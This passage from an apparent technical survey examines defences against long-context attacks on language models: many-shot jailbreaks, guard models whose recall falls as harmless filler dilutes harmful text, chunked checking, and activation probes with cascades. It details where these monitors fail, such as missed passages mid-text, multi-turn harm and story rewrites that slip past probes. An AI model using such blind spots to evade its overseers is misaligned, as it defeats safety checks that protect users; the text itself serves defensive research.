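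The projection is sensitive to small changes in the value of R at which failure is assumed to begin. With cleaned input, the original model's R had already fallen below 1 at 48 examples (the logarithm of R was −0.06), yet 99% of its replies were still appropriate. If the fine-tuned model also kept replying appropriately down to that level, the same arithmetic would put its failure beyond 10,000 examples, more than a million-token window could hold, instead of a quarter of the way through the window.

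The shape of the curve is uncertain too. Arora and colleagues fitted several laws to the first 5% of the points from their toy models and used them to predict the rest. The power law's average error was 0.062, compared with 0.049 for the law based on odds. On real models, the two laws fit the full curves about equally well, but laws that fit similarly within the tested range can predict different results outside it.

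Ackerman and Panickssery point out that Anil and colleagues saw no change in slope up to hundreds of examples in larger models, and that training on longer attacks might fix any later weakness. Both points are reasonable and could be tested directly and cheaply, since training the same model on 4,000 examples of 131,072 tokens would cost about $170 at the earlier rates. Measuring R also takes few prompts. At each length, 100 were enough to estimate most slopes to within 0.001 or 0.002.

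Work on a different attack offers some evidence that short training can protect at greater lengths. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, studied adversarial suffixes, strings of tokens that an optimisation program adds to the end of a harmful request. They proved, for a simplified model, a bound on the error that depends on

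√(length of the attack) / length used in training

If the attack becomes 100 times longer, training examples need to be only ten times longer to keep this ratio the same. In experiments on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success of suffixes of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every case. Training on 50-token suffixes took about 50% longer.

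This rule can't be applied directly to many-shot attacks, because its proof concerns a one-layer model that learns linear regression and assumes that the attack is not much longer than the rest of the prompt. In a many-shot attack, the bad examples make up nearly the whole prompt. The ratio also predicted success rates on all five models only when they were tested with the same attack used in training. Longer training suffixes did not help against PAIR, in which another model writes the jailbreak in ordinary language. PAIR's success rate on Vicuna-7B fell from 84% to 42% after training with 20-token suffixes, but was 55% after training with 50-token suffixes.

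### Meta's mitigation and outside tests

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta used the same basic approach in a released family of models, fine-tuning on examples of safe behaviour in contexts that contain unsafe demonstrations. The paper describes the result as "effectively neutralizing" even attacks with 256 examples, with little or no effect on false refusals and most measures of helpfulness. If the defence held throughout the context window, it would largely answer the objection that fine-tuning only delays failure.

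The evidence that Meta's fine-tuning works is thin. Meta does not state how many training examples it used, how long they were or how resistance changed with the number of demonstrations in the prompt. At 170 tokens each, 256 demonstrations would fill only about a third of the models' 128,000-token window. The published comparison covers only the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, and uses internal tests that outsiders can't reproduce. Meta also had no harmless counterparts for its many-shot test, so it did not measure false refusals there.

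Results for the smallest model in the family are much worse. Ackerman and Panickssery started from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which, with 48 bad examples, gave an inappropriate answer to 45% of the first set of harmful questions. Chen and colleagues measured a failure rate of 63.5% on the same model, though their table gives this figure for 32 examples and their text gives it for 64. Arora and colleagues also concluded that the model's instruction tuning failed to prevent the attack.

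These findings are compatible with Meta's results for the 405B model, because the mitigation may have worked well at 405 billion parameters and poorly at 8 billion. Meta reports that its 8B models needed a higher proportion of safety data than its 70B models to become equally safe, and that larger models were better at telling adversarial requests from borderline ones. It also used different mixtures of safety data for different model sizes. A developer therefore can't assume that a mitigation reported to work for one model will protect another, even within the same family.

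### Newer models and other patterns

Some later models resist the attack better but are not immune. Chen and colleagues found that with 256 bad examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 10.7% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 failed 12.1% of the time, and that both rates had risen with the number of examples. Neither model is recent as of late 2026.

Outsiders often cannot tell what the training has achieved in current models. In *For Research Purpose Only* (2026), many-shot prompts with 256 examples never succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's safety filters had blocked them before they reached the model. The filters make users safer, but the result doesn't show how well the model itself resists such prompts. Many companies also withhold the token probabilities needed to calculate R. The developers could switch off the filters, measure the slope up to the full context window and publish it.

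Even a slope of zero would address only one way in which long contexts lead to harm. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on harmful requests whose purpose was clear only from pieces of information in different parts of the context. The models generally refused the same requests when they were stated openly, but refused less often when they had to infer the purpose, particularly in longer contexts. They could often find and combine the pieces, so poor comprehension was not the main cause. Letting them reason for longer helped somewhat but required more compute.

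Many-shot examples, like most of Huang and colleagues' tasks, give a model little practice at this. Their final request is openly harmful, and the right response is to ignore everything before it, which would be the wrong approach to learn for a case like Maria's folder.

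## Guard models that check long text in pieces

Fine-tuning changes the model that answers, so a developer has to repeat it for every new model. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) defines a guard as a separate model that assesses another model's inputs or outputs without modifying that model. A company can put one guard in front of several models, keep it when those models change, and update it independently. But the guard still has to recognise harm in a long text, and its developers face the same shortage of long examples.

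### What a guard receives and returns

A guard receives instructions, a list of forbidden categories and the text to judge, and returns a short verdict. Meta's Llama Guard labels text "safe" or "unsafe" and lists the categories an unsafe text violates. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a third verdict, "controversial", which a company can treat as safe or unsafe. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard that returns a verdict, the most likely category and a confidence score. The application then blocks the text, logs it or sends it for review.

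Developers train guards almost entirely on short texts. None of HaloGuard's 1.2 million training examples is longer than 1,200 tokens, and its developers report that most guards have a fixed window of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) introduces a guard that reads at most 512 tokens. Guards built from a general model can often accept much longer inputs, but their training includes few long examples.

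### The same passage in a longer text

*LongGuard* tests what happens when guards receive long inputs anyway. The researchers took short passages from 17 public test sets, each already labelled safe or unsafe, and inserted them into harmless text from Wikipedia. The Wikipedia text was either random or on a subject similar to the passage's. They varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words (roughly 340 to 44,000 tokens) and put the passage in one of five positions from start to end. This produced 30,400 texts, 58% of them unsafe.

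They tested 13 guards. Two of these can return a "controversial" verdict, so each appears twice, once in a strict setting that counts the verdict as unsafe and once in a loose setting that counts it as safe. This makes 15 entries in total, and the table shows six of them.

| Guard | Unsafe recall, 256 words | Unsafe recall, 4,096 words | Unsafe recall, 32,768 words | Safe texts passed, 256 → 32,768 words |
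|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 81.1% → 79.9% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% | 67.2% → 77.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% | 84.8% → 95.3% |
| NemotronGuardV3-8B | 78.1% | 36.9% | 16.9% | 86.3% → 54.1% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% | 92.1% → 98.3% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% | 83.8% → 56.9% |

Across all 15, unsafe recall fell by an average of 50.1 points from the shortest to the longest texts, while the share of safe texts that passed rose by only 1.3 points.

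That second average includes changes in both directions. Eleven of the 15 models passed more safe texts as the length grew, because they labelled more texts safe overall, including unsafe ones. At 32,768 words, ShieldGemma-9B passed every text, safe or unsafe. The other four models sometimes gave malformed answers with no usable verdict, which the researchers counted as errors. At the greatest length, 39.7% of WildGuard's answers were malformed. A company that blocked every text that received a malformed answer would catch more unsafe texts than the table shows, with no more false alarms than the table already includes.

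A guard model's score on short texts was a poor predictor of its score on long ones. At 256 words, WildGuard caught slightly more unsafe texts than OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, but at 32,768 words WildGuard caught almost none, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard caught more than two-thirds. A developer who compared them on an ordinary short-text benchmark could easily choose the one that performs worse on long texts.

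Guards found the passage most often when it was at the start or end of the text. In prompts of 16,384 words, recall was about 31 points higher there than at positions in between. Recall was two to four points higher when the filler was on a similar subject to the passage, so guards do not seem to have caught the passages merely because they stood out. In a smaller test of six guards with filler from real chats, code and Chinese Wikipedia, average recall fell by 33 to 41 points.

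### Separating dilution from length

As filler accumulates, the text gets longer and the harmful passage becomes a smaller part of it. Dilution is the weakening of the passage's signal as the harmless text around it grows. To separate it from the effect of length, the researchers built control texts that repeat the unsafe passage until they reach the full length. These averages count each of the 13 guards once, in its strict setting if it has one:

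| Text around the unsafe passage | Unsafe recall, 256 words | Unsafe recall, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless filler | 76.0% | 25.1% |
| Copies of the same passage | 85.4% | 67.5% |

The control texts are just as long but consist entirely of a harmful passage repeated a hundred times. Recall fell by 18 points on these texts and by 51 points on the texts with filler, which suggests that dilution caused most of the loss. The split between dilution and length is only approximate. Repetition also gives the guard a hundred chances to detect the passage, including at the start and end of the text, so the control may understate the effect of length.

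Another experiment supports the same explanation. In texts of 8,192 words or more, six guards caught 47.8% of the unsafe passages. When the researchers hid everything except the passage and the guard's instructions, recall rose to 70.2%. When they left an equal amount of filler visible instead, recall fell to 24.0%. Shortening what a guard sees therefore helps only if the harmful part remains. The guards also flagged nearly a quarter of the texts when nothing harmful was visible, so some of their measured recall comes from chance.

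Dilution also affects guards that don't write a verdict. In *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, Ronchetti (2026) names it as one reason why a classifier that reads a model's internal activations gets worse on long texts.

### From attention to verdict

The researchers traced dilution through the same six guards in three steps, starting with attention. A guard's verdict depends on what it computes at the last token of its input, and that token's attention weights sum to one. Suppose an attention head gives each token of a 100-token harmful passage 20 times the weight of a filler token. With 200 tokens of filler, the passage receives 2,000 / (2,000 + 200), or 91% of the weight. With 40,000 tokens of filler, it receives 2,000 / (2,000 + 40,000), or about 5%.

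Averaged over all heads and layers, measured attention to the unsafe passage fell only by a factor of three to five as the text grew 128 times longer, from 256 to 32,768 words. It did not fall in the control texts.

The second step is the output score. Before it writes a verdict, the guard assigns one score to "unsafe" and another to "safe". The margin is the "unsafe" score minus the "safe" score, and a positive margin produces the verdict "unsafe". As filler accumulated, the margins on unsafe texts shrank in all six guards, and in several of them many fell below zero. The third step is the missed detection, which occurs because a negative margin produces the verdict "safe".

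Attention, margin and recall were also correlated after the researchers controlled for length, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.83 over 48 combinations of guard and length. These correlations fit the explanation but don't establish cause, so the researchers took the few heads that attend most selectively to unsafe passages and multiplied their attention to the passage by eight. This raised recall by 6.4 points, while doing the same to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. The selected heads therefore affect recall, but strengthening them recovered only a small part of the loss.

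### Two repairs that leave the guard's weights alone

Chunked detection raises the harmful passage's share of what the guard reads:

1. Split the text into consecutive pieces of W words, where W is 64, 128, 256 or 512. A text of L words gives L / W pieces, rounded up.
2. Run the guard on each piece separately.
3. Flag the whole text if the guard flags any piece.

A 100-word harmful passage makes up 0.3% of a 32,768-word text but 39% of a 256-word piece. Checking text in pieces is already common advice. In its documentation for *Prompt Guard*, a small classifier with a 512-token window, Meta recommends splitting longer prompts and scanning the segments in parallel. HaloGuard's developers overlap the pieces so that a short passage cut by one boundary appears whole in the next piece.

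Attention-head sharpening keeps the text whole and changes how the guard reads it:

1. On labelled test texts, measure how much attention each head gives to an average token of the unsafe passage, and divide that by what it gives to an average token of filler.
2. Rank the heads by this ratio at each of eight lengths, average the ranks, and select the top 1%, 5% or 10%.
3. Whenever the guard runs, divide the attention scores in the selected heads by a temperature τ between 0.1 and 0.7 before turning them into weights.

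In those heads, the weight of token j for token i becomes proportional to

exp(q_i · k_j / (τ√d))

A temperature below 1 exaggerates existing differences in attention. In the example above, τ = 0.5 squares the ratio, raising it from 20 to 400, and the harmful passage's share of attention in a text with 40,000 tokens of filler rises from 5% to 50%. This works without first locating the passage, but it also increases attention to any harmless passage that these heads favour.

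The best settings depend on length, so the researchers made a table for each guard and repair, with separate entries for prompts and responses at each of the eight lengths. For each entry, they chose the setting with the highest F1 score, with no repair as one of the options. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of flags that are correct and R is unsafe recall. When the guard is used, it first checks the whole text normally. If it flags the text, that result is final. Otherwise, a program looks up the setting for that length and applies it.

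### Gains and costs

The researchers tested the repairs on five sets of texts: held-out texts from their own set, two sets of long attacks, and two sets of long responses. The table shows the average gain in points across all five. The score is F1, except on the attack sets, where it is recall because they contain no safe texts.

| Guard | Chunked detection | Attention-head sharpening |
|---|---|---|
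| NemotronGuardV3-8B | +40.0 | +26.8 |
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | +40.0 | +28.1 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | +26.4 | +11.5 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | +22.7 | +6.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | +1.8 | +1.6 |
| PolyGuard-7B | −0.1 | +1.3 |
| Average | +21.8 | +12.6 |

Chunking did almost nothing for the last two guards, which already scored well. But dilution affects them too, since both lost more than 40 points of recall between 256 and 32,768 words. In four of the five test sets, at least half the texts have fewer than about 4,100 words, and both guards still work well at those lengths. So chunking may help them more on very long texts than the averages suggest.

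With chunking, all six guards caught every many-shot jailbreak. This is easier than it sounds, because almost every chunk of such a prompt contains harmful material. The same procedure would probably also flag a prompt from a content moderator who pastes in 200 abusive posts, but the test set contains no safe texts, so it cannot be used to measure such false positives.

These repairs are training-free in that they change no model's weights, but the researchers chose the settings on labelled data from 70% of the short passages and the synthetic texts built around them. Nobody had to read the synthetic texts to label them, since each one inherits the label of its passage. Chunking also needs very little of this data. A single fixed setting for all lengths achieved 20.4 of the 21.8 points. In the longest texts, all four piece sizes had average F1 scores between 76 and 78, compared with 40 for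 the unaided guards, so a developer could pick a reasonable piece size without any long examples.

Sharpening depends more on labelled data, because it uses the position of each unsafe passage to select the heads. It also requires access to the guard's internals, so it can't be used with guards that a company offers only as an online service. Its gains grew with text length, but at 32,768 words its best setting reached an F1 score of only 56, well below chunking.

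In return, sharpening requires less processing than chunking. At the greatest length, the guards processed 1.8 times as many tokens with sharpening as without it, and 2.9 times as many with chunking. The chunking figure includes the first reading of the whole text and a new copy of the instructions for each piece. The difference in arithmetic operations is smaller because attention within a short piece requires few of them. By the earlier formula, chunking would take roughly twice the operations of a single reading for a guard with 8 billion parameters. The guard can also process the pieces in parallel.

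### How false alarms add up

Chunked detection gives the guard many chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags a harmless piece with probability p, and errors on different pieces are independent, then a harmless text of N pieces has a false positive rate of

1 − (1 − p)^N

The table compares this formula with the rates that *LongGuard* reports for texts of 32,768 words, averaged over six guards.

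| Pieces | Words per piece | Expected if p = 0.1% | Expected if p = 1% | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 512 | 6% | 47% | 34.9% |
| 128 | 256 | 12% | 72% | 45.4% |
| 256 | 128 | 23% | 92% | 57.7% |
| 512 | 64 | 40% | 99% | 75.5% |

The measured rates combine false positives on the safe passage with false positives on the text around it. Many of the safe passages come from tests of borderline cases, and the guards wrongly flagged 14.2% of the safe texts that fitted into a single piece of 256 words. If they flagged the safe passage in a long text at the same rate, a false positive rate of only about 0.36% on each of the other 127 pieces would bring the total to 45.4%.

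Even that rate may be too optimistic for real documents. Before building the test, the researchers ran the Wikipedia filler through several guards from the same list and discarded every passage that any of them flagged. A company's documents would include the medical notes, crime reports and security manuals that this screening tends to remove.

With the table of settings, which avoids the worst combinations, chunking raised the average false positive rate on the researchers' own test from 16.9% to 29.4%, and sharpening raised it to 21.9%. The published scores imply that chunking also raised the share of unsafe texts caught from roughly 54% to 84%. If 1,000 of 100,000 texts were unsafe, the unaided guards would catch about 540 and wrongly flag about 16,700 harmless ones. With chunking, they would catch about 840 and wrongly flag about 29,100. In either case, about 97% of flagged texts would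 be harmless, so a company could not reasonably block them all automatically.

The problem grows with the context window. A million tokens, or about 750,000 words, make about 2,930 pieces of 256 words. A guard that wrongly flags 0.36% of harmless pieces would flag about ten, on average, in a harmless text of that length. To keep the false positive rate for the whole text at 1%, it could wrongly flag only about one piece in 290,000.

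A developer can check that a guard's false-alarm rate is no higher than one in 290,000 without any long examples. If the guard raises no false alarms on about 870,000 harmless pieces, the developer can be 95% confident that it meets this target. Short harmless text is plentiful, but the labels would have to be extremely accurate. HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 of their guard's apparent errors on public benchmarks and concluded that 51.5% were mistakes in the benchmarks' labels. They were judging by their own policy, but even a much smaller share of wrong labels would far outnumber errors that occur once in 290,000 pieces.

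In practice, a guard's errors on pieces of the same text are not independent. A guard that wrongly flags one page of a toxicology textbook will probably flag others. For a given error rate per piece, this clustering reduces the share of harmless texts that the guard flags, but concentrates the false alarms on people with legitimate work in sensitive fields.

Larger pieces mean fewer chances for a false alarm, but harmful content is again diluted by the text around it. HaloGuard's developers give the example of a 10,000-token input, which takes about four passes to check in windows of 4,096 tokens that each start 2,048 tokens after the last. A window of that size is more than three times as long as the guard's longest training example. The developers recommend the method mainly for checks that run in the background, where delays matter less.

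A second check can remove many false alarms. Because the guard flags a particular piece, a larger model can review it with little compute, or a person can read it in about a minute, though either may judge the piece differently after seeing the rest of the text.

### Harm that no single piece contains

Chunking relies on at least one piece looking harmful by itself. In Maria's folder, the court order is an ordinary legal document and the request for a friendly note looks innocent. A guard that reads them separately should pass both, so it will miss that sending the note would violate the order not to contact Maria. Overlapping windows do not help when the relevant passages are 30,000 tokens apart.

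*LongGuard* could not reveal this weakness, because its main test adds filler to passages already labelled unsafe, and the two attack sets contain openly harmful requests. The measured gains therefore apply to harm buried in a long text, and are probably too high for harm that develops over a conversation or an agent's work.

Agent transcripts provide a test closer to this second kind. *AgentDoG* ran ShieldGemma on transcripts turn by turn because the guard's window holds only 8,192 tokens, and flagged a transcript if the guard flagged any exchange between user and agent. The 27-billion-parameter version caught 2.8% of the unsafe transcripts in ATBench, and the 9-billion version caught 3.2%.

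Splitting the transcripts was only part of the problem. LlamaGuard3-8B received them whole and still caught only 6.8%, and Qwen3Guard caught 10.8%. Under their standard instructions, both guards judge only the last message, which suits a chat where the guard has already checked the earlier ones. In a transcript, the harmful action may come in the middle, followed by a polite closing message that shows no sign of it. More text does not help these guards much if they are trained and instructed to judge one message.

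### Guards trained on whole transcripts

In 2026, researchers began training guards on complete agent transcripts. *AgentDoG* trained a 4-billion-parameter guard on synthetic transcripts, each labelled unsafe if any step was unsafe. The guard caught 95.6% of the unsafe transcripts in ATBench and wrongly flagged 10% of the safe ones. The ATBench transcripts come from the same generation process as the training set, but they use different tools.

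In *BraveGuard*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) trained existing guards on real agent runs instead of transcripts written entirely by a model. They collected 110 papers on attacks against agents, extracted 32 attack methods and 28 kinds of risk, and turned these into 7,308 tasks of two to five steps. Each step looks plausible alone, but together the steps cause harm. An agent carried out the tasks on a computer, and an annotation program labelled each complete run. After training the guards on these runs, the team used their errors on a separate validation set to decide which tasks to add next.

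The guards were tested on AgentHazard, a benchmark in which harm also builds up over several steps. The published scores for runs by a GPT-5.5 agent imply 195 unsafe transcripts and 68 safe ones, and the last column of this table is calculated using those counts.

| Guard or judge | Unsafe transcripts flagged | Safe transcripts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Guard-8B, before training | 1.0% | 1% |
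| AgentDoG-Qwen2.5-7B | 60.5% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4, with instructions to judge transcripts | 85.1% | 57% |
| Qwen3-Guard-8B, after training on whole runs | 91.3% | 38% |

The rise from 1.0% to 91.3% is strong evidence that a guard can learn to recognise harm spread over several steps when its training examples contain such harm. But the trained guard also flagged 38% of the 68 safe transcripts. Its accuracy was 83.7%, compared with 74.1% for a guard that flagged everything. The 38% is a rough estimate because the sample is small, but any false positive rate near that would make the guard impractical for automatically blocking an agent's work.

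The training tasks seem to matter as much as the format. When Feng and colleagues trained the same guard on tasks from a fixed, hand-specified list of risks, it caught 61.5% of unsafe transcripts. Adding risks from recent papers raised this to 79.6%, and adding tasks based on the guard's errors raised it to the final 91.3%.

These guards address harm spread over several steps better than they address long text. ATBench's transcripts average under 4,000 tokens, less than a tenth the length of the longest texts in *LongGuard*, and the tasks in *BraveGuard* have at most five planned steps. It is not yet known whether dilution would affect such guards on transcripts of hundreds of steps. Training them on transcripts of that length would bring back the difficulty of finding, labelling and processing long examples.

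*Defensive M2S* (2026) offers a way to avoid some of those drawbacks by compressing the conversation before the guard checks it. The researchers trained three existing guards on compressed multi-turn conversations and applied the same compression when using them. In their experiments, compression left about 5% of the original length, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens would shrink to about 5,000. The guard can then process early and late turns together, which chunking does not allow, and its training examples are short.

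However, the text is compressed before the guard checks it, so the compression must keep the details that matter. *TRACE* (2026), a study of compression for agent transcripts, identifies selecting rare safety cues from long, noisy records as a common bottleneck for systems that look beyond single messages. The compressed version of Maria's folder would have to keep both the court order and the later ruling, although neither looks dangerous and together they may fill only a few lines out of 50,000 tokens.

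## Classifiers that read the model's internal activations

A guard model reads a long text from scratch, although the answering model has already read it. An activation probe, a small classifier, avoids this second reading by using the answering model's activations, the vectors of numbers that the model computes for each token. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that the simplest kind of probe performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model, while adding virtually no computation.

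Training a probe doesn't change the answering model's weights, but the probe works only for that model. The developer needs access to the model's internals and, unlike with a guard, has to train a new probe when the model changes.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues tested whether probes trained on short text still work on inputs of up to about a million tokens. Their probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks in users' messages to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google DeepMind drew on this work for the probes it deployed in public versions of Gemini.

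### From a token's activations to a verdict

A probe reaches its verdict in four steps:

1. The model reads the text. At a layer about halfway through the model, each token j has a vector x_j.
2. A small neural network converts x_j into a shorter vector y_j, and the probe computes a score s_j = v · y_j. Training sets the network and the vector v. Linear probes, the simplest kind, skip the network and compute the score directly from x_j.
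3. The probe combines the scores of all n tokens into one number, S.
4. If S is above a threshold, the application blocks the request or sends it for another check.

The third step largely determines how well a probe copes with long text. Kramár and colleagues compared several ways of doing it, including these:

- **Average:** S = Σ_j s_j / n
- **Attention weighting:** S = Σ_j a_j s_j / Σ_j a_j, where a_j = exp(q · y_j)
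- **Maximum:** S = max_j s_j
- **Maximum of rolling means:** S = max_t (Σ_j a_j s_j / Σ_j a_j), where each sum covers only the m tokens ending at token t

Here q is another vector learned during training, and m is 10 by default. All of these probes except the average normally have ten heads, each with its own v, and add up the heads' results.

Suppose one token of an attack scores 10, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any text with S above 0. Attention weighting gives the attack token 100 times the weight of any other token. For simplicity, each rolling mean gives all ten tokens equal weight.

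| Method | S for 10 tokens | S for 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.1 | −0.999 |
| Attention weighting | 9.1 | −0.89 |
| Maximum | 10 | 10 |
| Maximum of rolling means | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The average stops detecting the attack at 11 tokens and attention weighting stops at 1,001, so attention weighting only delays dilution. Dilution also weakens guard models on long text. The other two scores stay the same however much harmless text surrounds the attack.

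Taking the maximum has the opposite weakness. If a single harmless token in a long document scores 2, the maximum is 2 and the probe flags the document. The rolling mean around that token is (2 − 9) / 10 = −0.7, so the document passes. With rolling means, a false alarm usually requires several high scores close together.

### Short training examples and million-token tests

Kramár and colleagues list 3,175 training examples, none of them long: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks that develop over several turns. They trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data.

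The researchers made the long tests by adding code from several open-source projects to short requests. The harmless long texts average more than 900,000 tokens. The table includes one probe trained on long text and, for comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the input.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless texts flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
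| Average (linear probe) | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention weighting | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Maximum of rolling means | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Design found by automated search | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.53% |
| Attention weighting, trained on long text | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Maximum | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.14% |
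| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The averaging and attention probes detected most short attacks but missed nearly all the long ones. The rolling-means probe, trained on the same short examples, missed only 3.0% of the long attacks. For this kind of attack, changing how the probe combines its scores gave most of the improvement that training on long examples did.

The remaining differences are small. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks, of which the long-trained probe missed about three, the rolling-means probe seven and the searched design eleven. The difference between three and seven misses could easily be due to chance.

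The searched design came from AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 designs, all trained only on short examples. The search still needed some long examples, because the scores that guided it came partly from long data. The rolling-means probe is therefore cleaner evidence that short training data can be enough.

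The overall error is a weighted average that counts a false alarm on ordinary requests far more than a missed attack, because attacks are rare and blocking ordinary users is harmful. Kramár and colleagues give the weights as 50 and 5, but their totals match weights of 50 and 2. At those weights, missing every long attack adds only 1.8 percentage points, so the attention probe could miss 87.9% of them and still have an overall error of 3.53%. With the stated weight of 5, the totals for the long-trained probe and the searched design would be about 3.9% and 4.2% instead of 2.38% and 2.53%, still close to each other.

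The error rates also depend on the threshold. When the researchers gave missed attacks a fifth of their usual weight, the best threshold allowed fewer false alarms. The rolling-means probe then missed 10.0% of long attacks and the searched design missed 30.3%, while each flagged less than 0.4% of the long harmless texts.

### False alarms from taking a maximum

Maximum scoring caught almost every long attack, but the version with 20 heads also flagged 82.1% of the long harmless texts. A probe trained with attention weighting and switched to maximum scoring only at inference flagged 44.0% of them.

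False alarms add up over tokens much as they do over the pieces that a guard checks. If the scores of harmless tokens were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 1,000 would average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of a million about 4.9. A threshold that suits short prompts can therefore be too low for long ones, and Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds on data without long texts. The average of ten independent scores would vary about a third as much as a single score, which helps explain why rolling means cause fewer false alarms.

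A developer could set a better threshold using long harmless texts, which are easy to find. But the classifier would miss more attacks at a higher threshold, and measuring how many more requires long harmful texts.

Cunningham and colleagues had proposed a related method for long text. Their probe keeps a running average of token scores, E_j = 0.5 s_j + 0.5 E_{j−1}, and takes its highest value. In the Gemini tests, it missed only 1.7% of long attacks but flagged 13.6% of long harmless texts and 75.4% of harmless conversations about cybersecurity. These false positives suggest that an average dominated by the last few tokens gives too little protection against stray high scores.

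### Why training on long text cost 22 times as much

Training the attention probe on long examples reduced its miss rate from 87.9% to 1.3%, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The main obstacle to training on long examples was memory.

For short examples, the researchers run Gemini over each text once and save the activations from a single layer. They then load them all into the processors' fast memory and make 1,000 training passes over them. This is efficient as long as the activations fit. In Reflection's Beam model, for example, each token has 5,120 numbers per layer, which take about 10 kilobytes at two bytes each. At that width, 3,175 examples of 1,000 tokens would take 33 gigabytes, which fits on one 80-gigabyte processor. Eight examples of a million tokens would take 82 gigabytes, which exceeds that processor's memory.

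With long examples, the program must keep moving activations from ordinary memory into fast memory, and the processors may have to wait for them. Kramár and colleagues used smaller batches and mixed long and short examples in every load, so that the proportion of each stayed steady during a pass. They also wrote their own loading system, which made about five times better use of the processors.

A company training one probe could probably afford the 22-fold increase in cost, because a probe is tiny and the large model doesn't have to process each text again on every pass, as it would in fine-tuning. The increase matters more when an automated search has to train thousands of designs, which is one of the reasons Kramár and colleagues give for avoiding long training data.

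### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

At the rates in the table, if one long text in 1,000 were an attack, about 93% of the rolling-means probe's flags would be wrong.

A cascade uses a language model for the cases that the probe can't settle. It has two thresholds, a lower one τ₁ and an upper one τ₂:

- If S is at or below τ₁, the text passes.
- If S is at or above τ₂, the cascade flags the text.
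- If S is between them, a language model reads the text and decides.

Kramár and colleagues got a lower overall error by using Gemini 2.5 Flash as a second stage after the probe than by using either alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every input. They report the share of inputs sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. Sending more than the best share increased the error, because the probe is sometimes right when Flash is wrong. The uncertainty ranges are wide, and they overlap for most of the combinations tested.

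A cascade can't catch an attack that the probe scores below τ₁, because the language model never receives it. A cascade that starts with an averaging probe would therefore probably miss most long attacks. The language model also has to work on long text. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.1% of long attacks, but the cheaper Flash Lite missed 55.4%, far more than the rolling-means probe. Using a cheaper language model could therefore make the cascade worse than the probe alone.

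Anthropic also uses cascades that begin with a probe, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, a digest of research. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own internal use of its models, starting with activation probes, followed by a model that reviews cases, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and finally people. According to *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough*, OpenAI's probes check the activations at every token the model generates.

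### Attacks that the long tests leave out

Probes did much worse when an attack developed over several turns. The rolling-means probe missed 26.3% of such attacks, compared with 13.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attention probe missed 29.3%, even though it was trained on long data. The listed training set contained only 41 multi-turn attacks, which may have been too few. More data might help, but it would have to contain harm that builds up over several turns, and adding code around a single request does not create that.

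In principle, probes have an advantage here over guards that check a text in separate pieces, because attention has already brought information from earlier tokens into each token's activations. In Maria's folder, the activations for the request to write a friendly note could reflect the court order 30,000 tokens back, and a window of ten tokens might then be enough to detect the problem. But if the model overlooked the order, the activations there would contain no sign of it. Kramár and colleagues' long tests don't measure whether probes can detect harm that depends on earlier text, because each long attack contains a request that is harmful by itself.

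Attackers can also disguise their requests. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite short attacks as parts of a story, and counted a rewrite as successful only if it still drew a harmful answer. The rolling-means probe missed 42.5% of the successful rewrites, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7%. The attack was fairly weak, since the rewriting model tried only once per request and got no feedback from the probe. The researchers acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

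The long test data is synthetic. The harmful request always comes at the start, at the end or just before the last code project, and the surrounding text is always code. If probes, like guard models, do worse on passages in the middle of a text, the 3.0% miss rate may be too low for requests placed there. The false positive rate could also be higher on real documents such as incident reports, which describe attacks at length for legitimate reasons.

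### Probes from a few unsafe examples

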